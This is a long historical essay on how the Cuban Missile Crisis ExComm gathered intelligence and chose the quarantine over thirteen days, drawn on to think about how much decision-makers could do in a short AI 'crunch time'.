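# The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm and AI Crunch Time: What Can Be Done in Days and What Needs Months

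## What was the ExComm, and what is a crisis window?

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962, after American reconnaissance found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. It lasted thirteen days, from 16 to 28 October, and the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* describes it as the closest the two powers came to nuclear conflict. President John F. Kennedy managed the crisis with a small group of officials called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and secretly taped many of the meetings. Because the crisis was short, dangerous and unusually well recorded, people still use it to judge how much a government can learn, decide and do in under two weeks. Some of those people now work on artificial intelligence, where the questions are whether those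 in charge will have days or months if the most important decisions arrive in a rush, and what they could do in either case.

### The thirteen days

In April 1961 Fidel Castro's government defeated an American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In July 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly agreed with Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter another invasion. President Kennedy warned publicly on 4 September that the United States would not tolerate offensive weapons there, and Soviet officials denied sending any. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* and the State Department's history give the main dates.

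- 14–16 October: A U-2 spy plane photographs Cuba on the 14th. Analysts identify missile sites on the 15th, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, tells Kennedy on the morning of the 16th.
- 16–21 October: Kennedy and his advisers deliberate in secret, mainly over an air strike or a naval blockade. On the 20th Kennedy chooses the blockade.
- 22 October: Kennedy reveals the missiles in a televised speech and announces a "quarantine", his name for the blockade, to stop offensive weapons from reaching Cuba.
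- 24 October: The quarantine takes effect. Some Soviet ships stop or turn back, but work on the missile sites continues.
- 26 October: Khrushchev offers in a private letter to settle the matter in return for a promise not to invade Cuba.
- 27 October: A second message from Khrushchev adds a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. A Soviet missile brings down a U-2 over Cuba and kills its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy answers the first letter, and that night his brother Robert privately assures the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters will go as well.
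- 28 October: Khrushchev announces that the missiles will leave Cuba.

In his *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962), Kennedy publicly offered to end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the weapons were removed under United Nations supervision. Khrushchev's letter of October 28, 1962 reported an order to dismantle the weapons, crate them and ship them home. Carrying out the bargain took longer than reaching it. The quarantine ran until November 20, when the dispute over Soviet bombers in Cuba was settled, and the Jupiter missiles did not leave Turkey until April 1963.

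### Who sat on the ExComm

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to help presidents coordinate domestic, foreign and military policy. Under President Eisenhower it met every week. Plotkin (2011), an archivist at the Kennedy Library, recounts how a Senate subcommittee attacked this system in 1960 as bureaucratic and having too many committees. Kennedy had supported that critique as a senator. As president he preferred to consult individuals he thought had something to contribute, and the Council met less often. When Bundy brought the news about Cuba, Kennedy asked for his principal advisers, and they gathered shortly before noon the same day.

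The ExComm did not yet formally exist at the first recorded session, but the Miller Center's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) lists nine of its eventual twelve members among the participants. Official records describe the meetings on 20 and 21 October as ordinary meetings of the National Security Council, the 505th and 506th.

On 22 October, Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962), a short presidential order, formally established the committee to help run the executive branch during the crisis. It made Kennedy chairman, listed twelve other regular members by office, and set a daily meeting at 10 a.m. in the Cabinet Room. It gave the committee no vote and no powers of its own.

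Three of the twelve came from the State Department: Secretary Dean Rusk, Under Secretary George Ball, and Llewellyn Thompson, an ambassador-at-large who had recently served in Moscow. Two came from the Defense Department: Secretary Robert McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. General Maxwell Taylor attended as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services. The other six were Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, intelligence director John McCone, the president's special counsel Theodore Sorensen, and Bundy.

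People who were not on the list also attended. Plotkin counts another fifty-nine who eventually received clearance to attend. Donald Wilson of the United States Information Agency, the government's overseas broadcasting and publicity arm, came in place of his boss, Edward R. Murrow, who was ill. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* show Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, at the 21 October meeting.

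These people advised Kennedy, who made the decisions himself. The clearest evidence is in the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), which cover the afternoon of 20 October. McNamara opened by telling Kennedy that his advisers disagreed and had drafted competing plans. He argued for a blockade followed by negotiation, while Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs backed an air strike, as did Dillon and McCone with minor variations. Nobody called a vote, and after more than two hours of argument Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and to prepare an air strike in case it failed. Taylor wanted any strike to hit Soviet aircraft too, but Kennedy ordered plans for striking only the missiles and their sites. A week later he authorized the private assurance about Turkey without telling the full committee.

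Once formally established, the ExComm also assigned tasks. At its first official session, on 23 October, Kennedy approved the quarantine proclamation and extended tours of duty for some servicemen. He also gave McNamara limited authority to order retaliation if someone attacked a U-2 and the president could not be reached. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) show that Robert Kennedy was to check a point of shipping law, and Ball and McCone were to find persuasive evidence for the United Nations.

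### The three parts of a crisis window

A crisis window is the time between when someone who can act notices a danger and when action can no longer change the outcome much. It may open long after the danger began. In Cuba the gap was about three months. Khrushchev and Castro made their agreement in July and construction started in late summer, but Kennedy's window opened only on 16 October. Earlier detection would have lengthened the window even if the Soviets had done nothing differently.

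Leaders must make a choice at some point within the window, and the danger itself does not always set the deadline. At the first meeting, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library (1996), McNamara guessed that the discovery would become fairly widely known within a week. Kennedy thought they had only two or three days. Once the news was out, the administration would need a policy to announce, whatever stage the missile sites had reached.

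A crisis window closes when the choice can no longer change the outcome. On the first day, McNamara proposed a rule that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them before a crew launched one. Rusk replied that firing those missiles would bring general nuclear war, so Moscow would have much more to consider than whether a particular launcher was ready. McNamara answered that Washington did not know how firmly Moscow controlled the warheads.

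I would not treat that exchange as a quarrel over a single deadline, because different options can expire at different times.

How long a crisis window lasts depends on the action being considered. An air strike lost much of its value once crews could launch the missiles. A blockade could stop only shipments that had not yet reached Cuba. A negotiated withdrawal stayed possible throughout and ended the crisis.

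### Time to decide and time to build

A decision-only window is so short that people can choose among existing means but cannot develop and test new ones. For example, a family that wakes to the smell of smoke can leave by the stairs or a window, use the kitchen extinguisher, phone the fire brigade and push wet towels under a door, but they have no time to design and install a sprinkler system. Good judgment still matters a great deal in choosing among the available options.

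A technical-work window is long enough to design, build, test and use something new. Suppose a builder tells the same family in March that their roof will not last another winter. They can compare designs, hire roofers, test the new roof with a hose, find a leak beside the chimney and have it fixed before November. Designing, building, testing and learning from the result make up a design-test cycle, and the family has time for more than one.

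The calendar alone does not separate the two kinds of window. What counts is how many cycles fit, and a rough sum gives the answer:

cycles available = (length of window − time spent deciding − time needed to put the result to use) ÷ length of one cycle

A crisis window is decision-only if the time left after deciding is too short for even one attempt at building, testing and distributing a product. Kennedy's government spent six of its thirteen days getting from the first meeting to the speech, which left seven. That is enough for about seven attempts at a product that takes a day to build and test and almost no time to distribute, but not for one attempt at a product with a three-month cycle. This calculation can underestimate what people have time to do, because it counts only the days after the decision. Starting work during the debate gains days, but risks building the wrong thing.

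Preparing before a crisis gives leaders more options they can use once it starts. On 21 October, the chief of naval operations told Kennedy that forty Navy ships were already in position for a blockade, so Kennedy was choosing an option the Navy could begin within days.

### Why AI planners look back to 1962

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. His definition includes systems that fall short of "superintelligence" but still have effects that large. Crunch time is a concentrated period of important decisions shortly before or during the arrival of such AI.

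Rose Hadshar's *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) explains why the second term needs care. Hadshar pictures all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out on a timeline. If they cluster together, "crunch time" is a useful signal to stop building up resources and start using them. But they may form several clusters, or the most important ones may already have passed. Even a single cluster could last one day or five years, and could involve one actor making one decision or thousands of actors making thousands. Estimates of the likely length vary widely. Hadshar suggests that organizations prepare plans in advance for high-impact events, which would be useful under most of these patterns.

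The case for speed rests largely on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that the world may then have to meet major challenges far faster than its institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. It recommends building and testing useful AI tools early, and studying the problems in advance so that decision-makers need less time to understand them.

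Advice of this kind depends on estimates of how long things take, such as consulting allies, and past crises are one of the few places to check them. *President John F. Kennedy Tells the World* (James Lindsay, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) shows that although Kennedy had six days before the speech, allied leaders were mostly briefed on a decision already taken. President de Gaulle of France promised support but hinted that he would rather have been consulted. Prime Minister Diefenbaker of Canada was openly angry. The lack of consultation was due partly to the short time and partly to Kennedy's choice of secrecy. On the first day, he had remarked that warning the allies meant warning everybody.

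## How did intelligence open the window, and what set its deadline?

Kennedy's window opened on 16 October because of photographs an American U-2 had taken two days earlier. The missile equipment they showed had probably been arriving at the site for almost four weeks. During those weeks the intelligence agencies advised that such missiles were unlikely, and the government kept its aircraft away from that part of Cuba.

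The Soviet Union planned to base two kinds of missile in Cuba. Medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs) could fly about 1,020 nautical miles (1,900 kilometers), far enough to hit Washington, and their crews could launch them from a field. Intermediate-range ballistic missiles (IRBMs) had about twice the range but needed fixed concrete pads, which took longer to build.

### The September estimate

Officials discussed the possibility of missiles in Cuba long before anyone photographed one. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review finished a month after the missiles were discovered, reconstructs what the government knew and when. Soviet ships carrying arms began reaching Cuba in the last week of July. On 10 August McCone, the intelligence director, told colleagues that Moscow might put medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs) there, and on 23 August Kennedy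 ordered a study of what it would mean if Cuba had missiles that could reach the United States. Nobody yet had evidence of such missiles, and the missile units had barely left the Soviet Union.

On 19 September the intelligence agencies approved a joint forecast, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognized that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage from MRBMs and IRBMs in Cuba, but they doubted that it would put them there, because it had never done anything similar and the step would require far more willingness to risk conflict with the United States than Soviet leaders had yet shown. They thought a submarine base was more likely.

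No agency dissented. Lehman calls the judgment about Soviet risk-taking gravely wrong, but adds that the analysts had no reports of MRBMs when they made it. He criticizes them more strongly for underrating evidence they already had. The Soviet operation was moving much faster than earlier arms deliveries to Egypt, Iraq or Indonesia, and Soviet troops were very probably manning the new weapons.

McCone disagreed. On 10 September he cabled from his honeymoon on the French Riviera that he could not explain such costly air defenses unless they were there to hide something, perhaps MRBMs that would come later. He was right about the missiles but partly wrong about the purpose of the air defenses. According to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, the Soviets did plan to install the air defenses first, but only to protect the missiles from attack. Khrushchev thought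 that camouflage would hide the missiles.

People disagree about how much damage the forecast did. Lehman found no evidence that it influenced later decisions about reconnaissance. Holland thinks it made the limits on flights harder to reverse, but he still considers it less important than the missing photographs. That seems right, to the extent that the two can be separated, because reconnaissance flights could show what was on the ground, while nobody in Washington could know in September what Khrushchev would dare to do.

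### Six weeks without a look at San Cristóbal

In the summer of 1962, U-2s flew over Cuba twice a month. The flight of 29 August found launch sites for the SA-2, the antiaircraft missile that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The next day a U-2 strayed over Soviet territory in the Pacific, and just over a week later another failed to return from a flight over China. Every overflight now looked like it could cause an international incident.

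On 10 September Rusk, Bundy and Robert Kennedy met CIA officials at the White House. The CIA wanted two long flights over the parts of Cuba that the latest missions had missed. Rusk objected, and the group replaced them with four short ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would dash across small areas of the island. The planners also had to promise that no route crossed a known SA-2 site. The SA-2s surrounded the areas where the Soviets were about to install the ballistic missiles, so the flights avoided those areas too.

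Holland blames this decision for most of the delay, with good reason, but the CIA's own plan also had a gap. Lehman's account shows that nobody at the meeting felt an urgent need to return to the areas photographed on 29 August and 5 September, which included San Cristóbal in western Cuba, where the first MRBMs would appear. The two long flights would have missed San Cristóbal, but they would have finished sooner, so the question of where to look next would have come up earlier.

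Bad weather slowed the program. The CIA launched flights only when forecasters expected less than 25 percent cloud cover, and four flights needed more clear days than two would have. The program took 26 days, and the weather was too bad to fly on 20 of them. The last flight returned on 7 October without finding a ballistic missile.

Meanwhile, people on the ground had seen the missiles. On 12 September an observer in Havana watched a convoy carrying long objects under canvas, and on 17 September another saw a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal. The first report reached analysts on 21 September and the second on the 27th. By 3 October the analysts had combined both reports with other fragments and marked out an area to photograph. Holland adds that an agent had sent a message in secret writing about hidden work in the nearby mountains.

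The request came three weeks after the sighting because analysts had difficulty separating accurate reports from false ones. CIA files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before January 1962, all false or mistaken. In September alone the agency distributed 882 reports on events inside the country, many of them about real antiaircraft missiles that an untrained observer could easily confuse with larger ones.

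Some of the delay was avoidable. Few of the analysts were cleared to see the flight plans, so most waited for photographs of western Cuba without knowing that the September program left it out. Their request then spent another seven to ten days in an approval system that was built for occasional flights over the Soviet Union and required elaborate written justification for each mission.

McCone returned in late September and attacked the restrictions at a meeting on 4 October, after his staff had mapped the areas that no aircraft had covered for a month. On 9 October the responsible committee recommended one quick flight over San Cristóbal, and Kennedy approved it. A CIA specialist put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. Bad weather then delayed the flight several more days.

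### Two days from camera to president

On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew the mission and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Eight cans of film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington just before 10 a.m. the next day, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history by NGA, the agency that absorbed the center. Holland reports that shortly before 4 p.m. an analyst announced that there were MRBMs in Cuba.

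Documents in CIA's *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962* show how the news reached the president's advisers. Ray Cline, who ran the agency's analysis, returned to his office at 5:30 p.m. and found analysts waiting. They agreed on the main findings by about 9:30. Cline had planned to wait until morning to tell Bundy but telephoned him at about 10 p.m., speaking in veiled terms because the line was not secure. By 8:30 the next morning, Cline had a short memorandum and a rough map of the missiles' possible range. The president's advisers heard the evidence at 11:45.

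The photographs showed at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each about 67 feet (20 meters) long, and four probable launchers. The trailers could have carried either of two types of Soviet missile, one with a range of 700 nautical miles and the other with a range of about 1,100. Only the longer-range type could reach Washington. Analysts had to work out which type it was, how its crews would fire it and how much of the equipment they needed had arrived.

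The analysts did this by comparing the new pictures with photographs of similar sites in the Soviet Union, earlier photographs of the same Cuban fields, and reports from agents and refugees. They could also consult secret Soviet material, including missile manuals, supplied by Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* notes that many of the missile evaluations drew on this material. By 18 October the analysts had settled on the longer-range missile. *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) gives that conclusion. It was the first in a series of reports that the photographic center wrote with the intelligence committees on missiles and on atomic energy.

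Collection sped up once Kennedy lifted the limits on flights on 16 October. CIA's *Supplement 5 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) lists seventeen U-2 missions between 14 and 22 October, compared with two a month during the summer. From 23 October, Navy and later Air Force jets also photographed the sites from very low altitude. Dobbs's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* follows the first of these flights. Commander William Ecker left Key West at midday and crossed a missile site at about 1,000 feet. Couriers brought the film to Washington, half a dozen analysts studied it overnight, and Kennedy saw the pictures at 10 the next morning, 22 hours after Ecker took off.

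Kennedy could see striking new photographs within a day, but full analysis took longer, so the detailed judgments about readiness that he used were often based on photographs about two days old. *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation* (1962), dated 27 October, relied mainly on photographs from 25 October.

This speed came from changing how flights were approved, not from new technology. The aircraft, cameras, manuals, pilots and analysts already existed. According to Lehman, officials threw out the old approval procedures as soon as the first photographs came in.

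### What earlier or later discovery would have changed

According to Lehman's reconstruction, 17 September was the earliest date a camera could have photographed MRBM equipment at San Cristóbal. A successful flight that day would have given Kennedy about five and a half weeks before all the MRBMs were ready, instead of eleven days. But it would have taken very good luck. A U-2 did fly over another part of Cuba that day, and cloud covered its targets.

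A more realistic chance came on 29 September, when a U-2 photographed the Isle of Pines, off Cuba's southwestern coast. If planners had sent it over San Cristóbal instead, and the sky there had also been clear, Kennedy could have known about the missiles by about 1 October, which would have more than doubled his time.

Holland quotes Raymond Garthoff, a historian who worked on the crisis at the State Department, as arguing that discovering the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed the situation facing the president. Soviet shipping records suggest that even earlier discovery might have. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that has published many of the Soviet documents, dates the arrival of the first nuclear warheads to 4 October. Eight days passed between the first briefing and the start of the quarantine. At that pace, discovery on 1 October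 would still have come too late to keep the warheads out, but discovery in the third week of September might have allowed the Navy to intercept them at sea.

Holland argues that if the missiles had been discovered a week to ten days later, the first photographs would have arrived together with a judgment that some missiles could already be fired. Kennedy would also have had much less time before the congressional elections of 6 November. He might then have had to accept worse terms, such as an open trade for the American missiles in Turkey.

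The margin was even smaller than Holland suggests, because analysts began treating some of the missiles as operational on 18 October, three days after finding them.

### When the missiles would be ready

The main measure of the time left was an estimate of when Soviet crews could fire. McNamara gave an early figure at a meeting on 17 October. Joint evaluations followed on 18 and 19 October, then numbered supplements. The estimated dates changed in *Supplement 1* (20 October), *Supplement 4* (24 October) and *Supplement 6* (26 October). *Supplements 7* and *8* followed on 27 and 28 October.

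| Date of estimate | MRBMs | IRBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Three sites ready in two weeks | No date given |
| 18 October | 16 missiles ready to launch within 18 hours of an order; perhaps 32 ready in the next week | During December |
| 19 October | First regiment operational; second within a week | First site within six weeks; second 15–30 December |
| 20 October | Some missiles ready to launch in about 8 hours; sites fully ready between 20 October and 1 November | 1–15 December |
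| 24 October | Two sites fully ready on 25 October, three days later than previously estimated | No change |
| 26 October | One of those sites delayed by another day | No change |
| 27 October | Five of six sites fully ready; the sixth due on 28 October | No change; no missiles seen |
| 28 October | All 24 launchers fully ready | Building continues; no missiles seen |

The estimates in the table shift partly because the analysts changed what they meant by "ready". *Supplement 2*, of 21 October, distinguished two levels of readiness. A site with emergency capability could launch some missiles if ordered to. A site with full capability could fire its whole first load within about six to eight hours and reload within another four to six. Soviet crews were working toward full capability at every site. The analysts had noticed that the crews were not rushing to get individual missiles ready as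 they arrived, and at one site the launchers and missiles still stood bunched together in a field.

The American series was off by only one day in forecasting full readiness. A report by the Soviet missile commander, Major General Igor Statsenko, which the National Security Archive published, records that the division could strike from all 24 launchers on 27 October.

The estimates were harder to use as a deadline. McNamara had said on 16 October that any air strike must come before the missiles became operational, and two days later the analysts told the government to consider the first sixteen operational already. On a strict reading, McNamara's deadline had passed before Kennedy chose a policy. Dobbs therefore simplifies a little when he writes that photographs of missiles not yet ready to fire assured Kennedy, until the report of 27 October, that there was still time to negotiate. After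 18 October the danger grew, with more missiles ready each day and less warning before a launch, and Kennedy had to judge for himself how much of it he could accept.

### Which clocks Washington could slow

Washington had no way to slow the MRBMs short of an attack. The missiles, launchers and crews were already ashore when the U-2 found them, and work continued through the speech, the quarantine and the exchange of letters. The only cause of delay the analysts identified was heavy rain, which probably set one site back by a day.

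The IRBMs were different because they still had to cross the Atlantic. On the night of 24 October the CIA heard that three ships suspected of carrying ballistic missiles were changing course, and two days later they were still heading back toward the Soviet Union. Workers went on pouring concrete at the launch sites, but American analysts never saw an IRBM in Cuba. The IRBMs had set a December deadline, but because of the quarantine they might never become operational.

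The risk of a press leak set a shorter limit during the first week. The secret held for six days, longer than Kennedy had expected, until he announced it himself. It lasted that long partly because officials told very few people. Cline only hinted at the news over the telephone to Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, who did not at first understand that he meant missiles.

The secrecy that protected six days of private debate in October may also have delayed the start of that debate. In September, senior intelligence officials had forbidden their staff to publish anything about offensive weapons in Cuba without special approval, because a leak would limit the president's choices. As a result, the reports from San Cristóbal never appeared in the short intelligence summary that Kennedy read. Lehman estimated that without this restriction, Kennedy might have heard of suspicious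 activity there slightly more than a week earlier.

American forces also needed time to prepare, which set the earliest date for action, but action could come too late if the missiles became ready or word leaked first. At the first meeting, Kennedy asked how long a strike would take to organize and how many sorties it would need. Washington could save time by preparing for several choices at once, as it did with the blockade and the air strike.

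The fixed election date and the growing danger to the reconnaissance aircraft, on which every estimate depended, added to the time pressure. On 18 October the analysts believed that nine of 22 SA-2 sites were working, and *Supplement 3* put the figure at 23 of 24 by the 22nd. The Soviets let the flights pass until 27 October, when they shot down Major Anderson's U-2. If they had fired a week earlier, Kennedy might have had to choose between attacking the air defenses and no longer knowing how much time was left.

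### What thirteen days of collection missed

The photographs were good for finding large objects in open country but much less useful for counting people or finding warheads. Errors in those two tasks mattered most to anyone considering an invasion.

Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, but American estimates were far lower. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*, the estimates Garthoff compiled rose from 4,500 on 3 October to between 8,000 and 10,000 by 22 October, the day of Kennedy's speech, and to between 12,000 and 16,000 in November. Even in February 1963, after the government had had months to review the evidence, the State Department's *Soviet Forces in Cuba* put the number remaining at 17,000 after 5,000 or 6,000 had left, which implies a peak of about half the true figure. Castro later spoke of 40,000, and in 1988 Garthoff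 published a Soviet scholar's confirmation that the total had been 42,000.

The Soviet force also had tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against nearby troops and bases rather than distant cities. According to the National Security Archive, there were 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of about 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets (which the Americans called FROGs), and six bombs for aircraft. American officials had refugee reports of FROGs by 19 October, and a low-flying jet photographed a launcher on the 25th. But planners dismissed the possibility that it had nuclear warheads, and analysts mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defenses. McNamara and other American veterans of the crisis learned the truth in January 1992, when a Soviet general described the weapons at a conference in Havana.

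The National Security Archive considers it very likely that Soviet officers would have fired tactical nuclear weapons in the first salvo against an American landing. They were certainly physically able to, but it is less clear whether they had permission. A draft order allowed local commanders to use the weapons if they lost contact with Moscow, but the defense minister never signed it. Several Soviet veterans said they had received the same instructions orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a categorical order not to use the weapons without its approval, which suggests that Soviet leaders worried their commanders might otherwise do so.

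Advisers who supported an invasion badly underestimated its danger. American troops would have faced at least four times as many Soviet soldiers as the 22 October estimate allowed for, and the Soviet forces could have destroyed a landing force or the American base at Guantánamo with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon estimated 18,500 American casualties in an invasion without nuclear weapons. Anyone in the ExComm who opposed an invasion out of general caution had a stronger case than the intelligence showed.

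The third gap was the location of the MRBM warheads. Kennedy asked about it repeatedly. By the second week the analysts thought the warheads were probably at a guarded site near the port of Mariel. Dobbs studied the original film and interviewed Soviet officers for a 2008 book, and placed the warheads about 20 miles away at Bejucal, south of Havana. American aircraft had photographed Bejucal several times, and a CIA briefer had once called it the best candidate. The analysts lost interest because it had only one fence, while comparable American and Soviet sites had several. They also noted six odd-looking vans there but didn't realize the vans carried warheads.

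From 18 October, analysts reported that nobody had found nuclear warheads in Cuba but that the government should assume they were there. This assumption was correct, and it let Kennedy plan for warheads nobody had seen. The analysts made no similar assumption about the tactical weapons. More knowledge would not necessarily have been safer, however. Dobbs suggests that if Kennedy had known about Bejucal, he might have been tempted to bomb or seize it, which would have risked fighting between American troops and the Soviet guards.

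### Months for Moscow, days for Washington

The Soviet government had begun five months earlier. In a later account quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev said he had aimed to have the missiles in place before the Americans could do anything about them, which would have left Washington no window to act.

The General Staff presented its plan, Operation Anadyr, on 24 May, and Soviet leaders gave it final approval on 10 June. The *List of Troops and Commanders to take part in Operation "Anadyr"* (1962) shows that ten days later the military had named a commander, General Issa Pliyev, and laid out a headquarters staff of 133, including eight people for weather forecasting. The unit responsible for the warheads chose its people that June, according to a Soviet account published by the National Security Archive. Ships carried the force across the Atlantic from July onward. Khrushchev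 still had time to change the plan in September, when he added the Luna rockets and the aircraft bombs and rejected a proposal to send another type of short-range nuclear missile.

The Soviet side had 156 days from the first presentation to the day all 24 launchers were ready, while Kennedy's side had only the 11 days between the first briefing and that day.

The plan was unsound despite all that time. HistoryNet recounts that Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, warned Khrushchev early on that the Americans would easily spot the launchers because Cuba had so little cover. In July Statsenko flew over the island by helicopter and noticed the same thing. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* opens with him thinking there were not enough palm trees. The operation went ahead, and the crews' camouflage became effective only in the last days of October, long after the U-2s had found them. In his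 report afterward Statsenko criticized the General Staff's poor reconnaissance and ignorance of local conditions. Moscow had months to find and correct this mistake, but someone with authority still had to act on the warning.

Kennedy's speech on 22 October then put Moscow on a short timetable too. Khrushchev had expected the deployment to stay secret, and Holland doubts that he had planned enough for its discovery. The defense minister's telegrams to Pliyev show how quickly the orders had to change. On 22 October he told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but without using the missile forces or nuclear warheads. On the 25th he ordered that the IRBM warheads, which had just reached Cuba, stay aboard their ship and return to the Soviet Union. On the 27th he banned the use of tactical nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval.

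## How did the ExComm decide, and did the extra days change the outcome?

Kennedy's advisers began the week of 16 October expecting to bomb Cuba and ended it preparing a blockade. Both Kennedy brothers later said that a decision in the first 24 hours would have been more dangerous. The evidence mostly supports them, but it suggests that most of the benefit of waiting came within two or three days. Some people who had the whole week never changed their minds.

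### From air strike to quarantine

The first meeting was mostly about an attack. Elizabeth Cohn, whose chapter in Nathan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (1992) quotes the tape, notes that General Taylor mentioned a blockade only as a second stage after an air strike. Kennedy closed by listing three possibilities: bombing the missiles, a general air strike and an invasion. He was not ready to choose the larger two, but said "at least we're going to do number one". Bundy then asked whether Kennedy had definitely ruled out a political approach.

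McNamara and his deputy, Gilpatric, spent the last 40 minutes before the evening meeting outlining a political approach, a blockade and military action, according to the introduction to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. So a blockade without an air strike was already an option on the first day, and the group spent the rest of the week weighing it against the alternatives.

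- A strike on the missiles alone: Kennedy leaned this way at first. The Joint Chiefs agreed the same afternoon that they would rather do nothing than attack only the MRBMs.
- A wider air strike: The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit aircraft and other military targets as well. Bundy came to support an air strike, and so did Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy had called in.
- An invasion: Robert Kennedy pressed for one on the first day, as the historian Sheldon Stern shows from the tape in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. Taylor warned against stepping into the "deep mud of Cuba".
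- A blockade: McNamara argued for it at the decisive meeting, with support from Sorensen, Gilpatric and Stevenson.
- Diplomacy first: Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged this in a letter of 18 October. According to Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, nobody in the ExComm pushed hard for it.

Opinion turned on Thursday 18 October. That night Kennedy met nine advisers in the White House residence, where he had no recording equipment, then went to his office and dictated a summary. In the part printed in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, he said that opinion had switched during the day from a first strike on the missile sites and Cuban aircraft to a blockade. The blockade would begin on Sunday night, cover only offensive weapons at first, and tighten if necessary.

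One reason for the change was that the small strike discussed on Tuesday no longer looked small or reliable. On 17 October a U-2 found launch sites for longer-range missiles, which added targets. By 20 October, according to the minutes published by the JFK Library, the Joint Chiefs planned 800 sorties. McNamara expected such an attack to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. He also said it would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, and that Soviet crews could fire the rest.

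Kennedy also worried about West Berlin, which the Western powers held deep inside communist East Germany and could not easily defend. On 19 October he told the Joint Chiefs that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", as Stern recounts in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*. In another recorded discussion, Taylor said the answer to an attack on Berlin would be general war. Kennedy called a nuclear exchange "the final failure" and asked which action would make one less likely, according to History News Network. Berlin was not a decisive argument for the blockade, because Kennedy thought the Soviets might respond by blockading Berlin, but a blockade would at least not begin by killing Soviet soldiers.

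Several advisers objected to a surprise attack on principle. Robert Kennedy compared it to Pearl Harbor, and Rusk said on 20 October that a sudden strike had no support in law or morality.

The advocates of a strike also had a serious case, because a blockade would do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Taylor argued on 20 October that this was the last chance to destroy them, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them too well for anyone to find. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse each day. McNamara conceded that his blockade plan would be slow, would cause political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker.

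### Why a quarantine left later steps open

The order of the options mattered a great deal because Kennedy could impose a blockade and bomb later, but after bombing he could not go back to a blockade as if nothing had happened. He told the meeting on 20 October that if the blockade began on Sunday, they would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped, and could then choose the next move. Meanwhile the Air Force would prepare a strike. He also left oil off the list of banned cargoes so he could add it later as another step.

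People who expected to bomb in the end could support a blockade without giving up their position, which made agreement easier. McCone and Dillon wanted to follow the blockade with an air attack if the Soviets had not responded within 72 hours. Robert Kennedy liked a similar combination. Rusk called an air strike "chapter two" and thought the United States should first learn how the Russians and its own allies reacted. He also preferred to call the blockade a "quarantine", which sounded less like an act of war.

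The drawback of this flexibility was that a strike on Saturday the 27th would face more missiles ready to fire than one on Tuesday the 23rd, the earliest date on which the Joint Chiefs wanted to attack. They lost little by waiting until the 23rd, because they needed those days to prepare, but each day after that made a strike more dangerous. The quarantine was therefore the better first step only if Kennedy could reasonably hope that he would never need to order a strike.

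### Would a first-day decision have been worse?

In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), broadcast on 17 December, Kennedy said that about fifteen people had worked out the policy over five or six days and had often changed their views. He thought they probably would not have chosen as prudently if they had needed to act on the Wednesday, in the first 24 hours.

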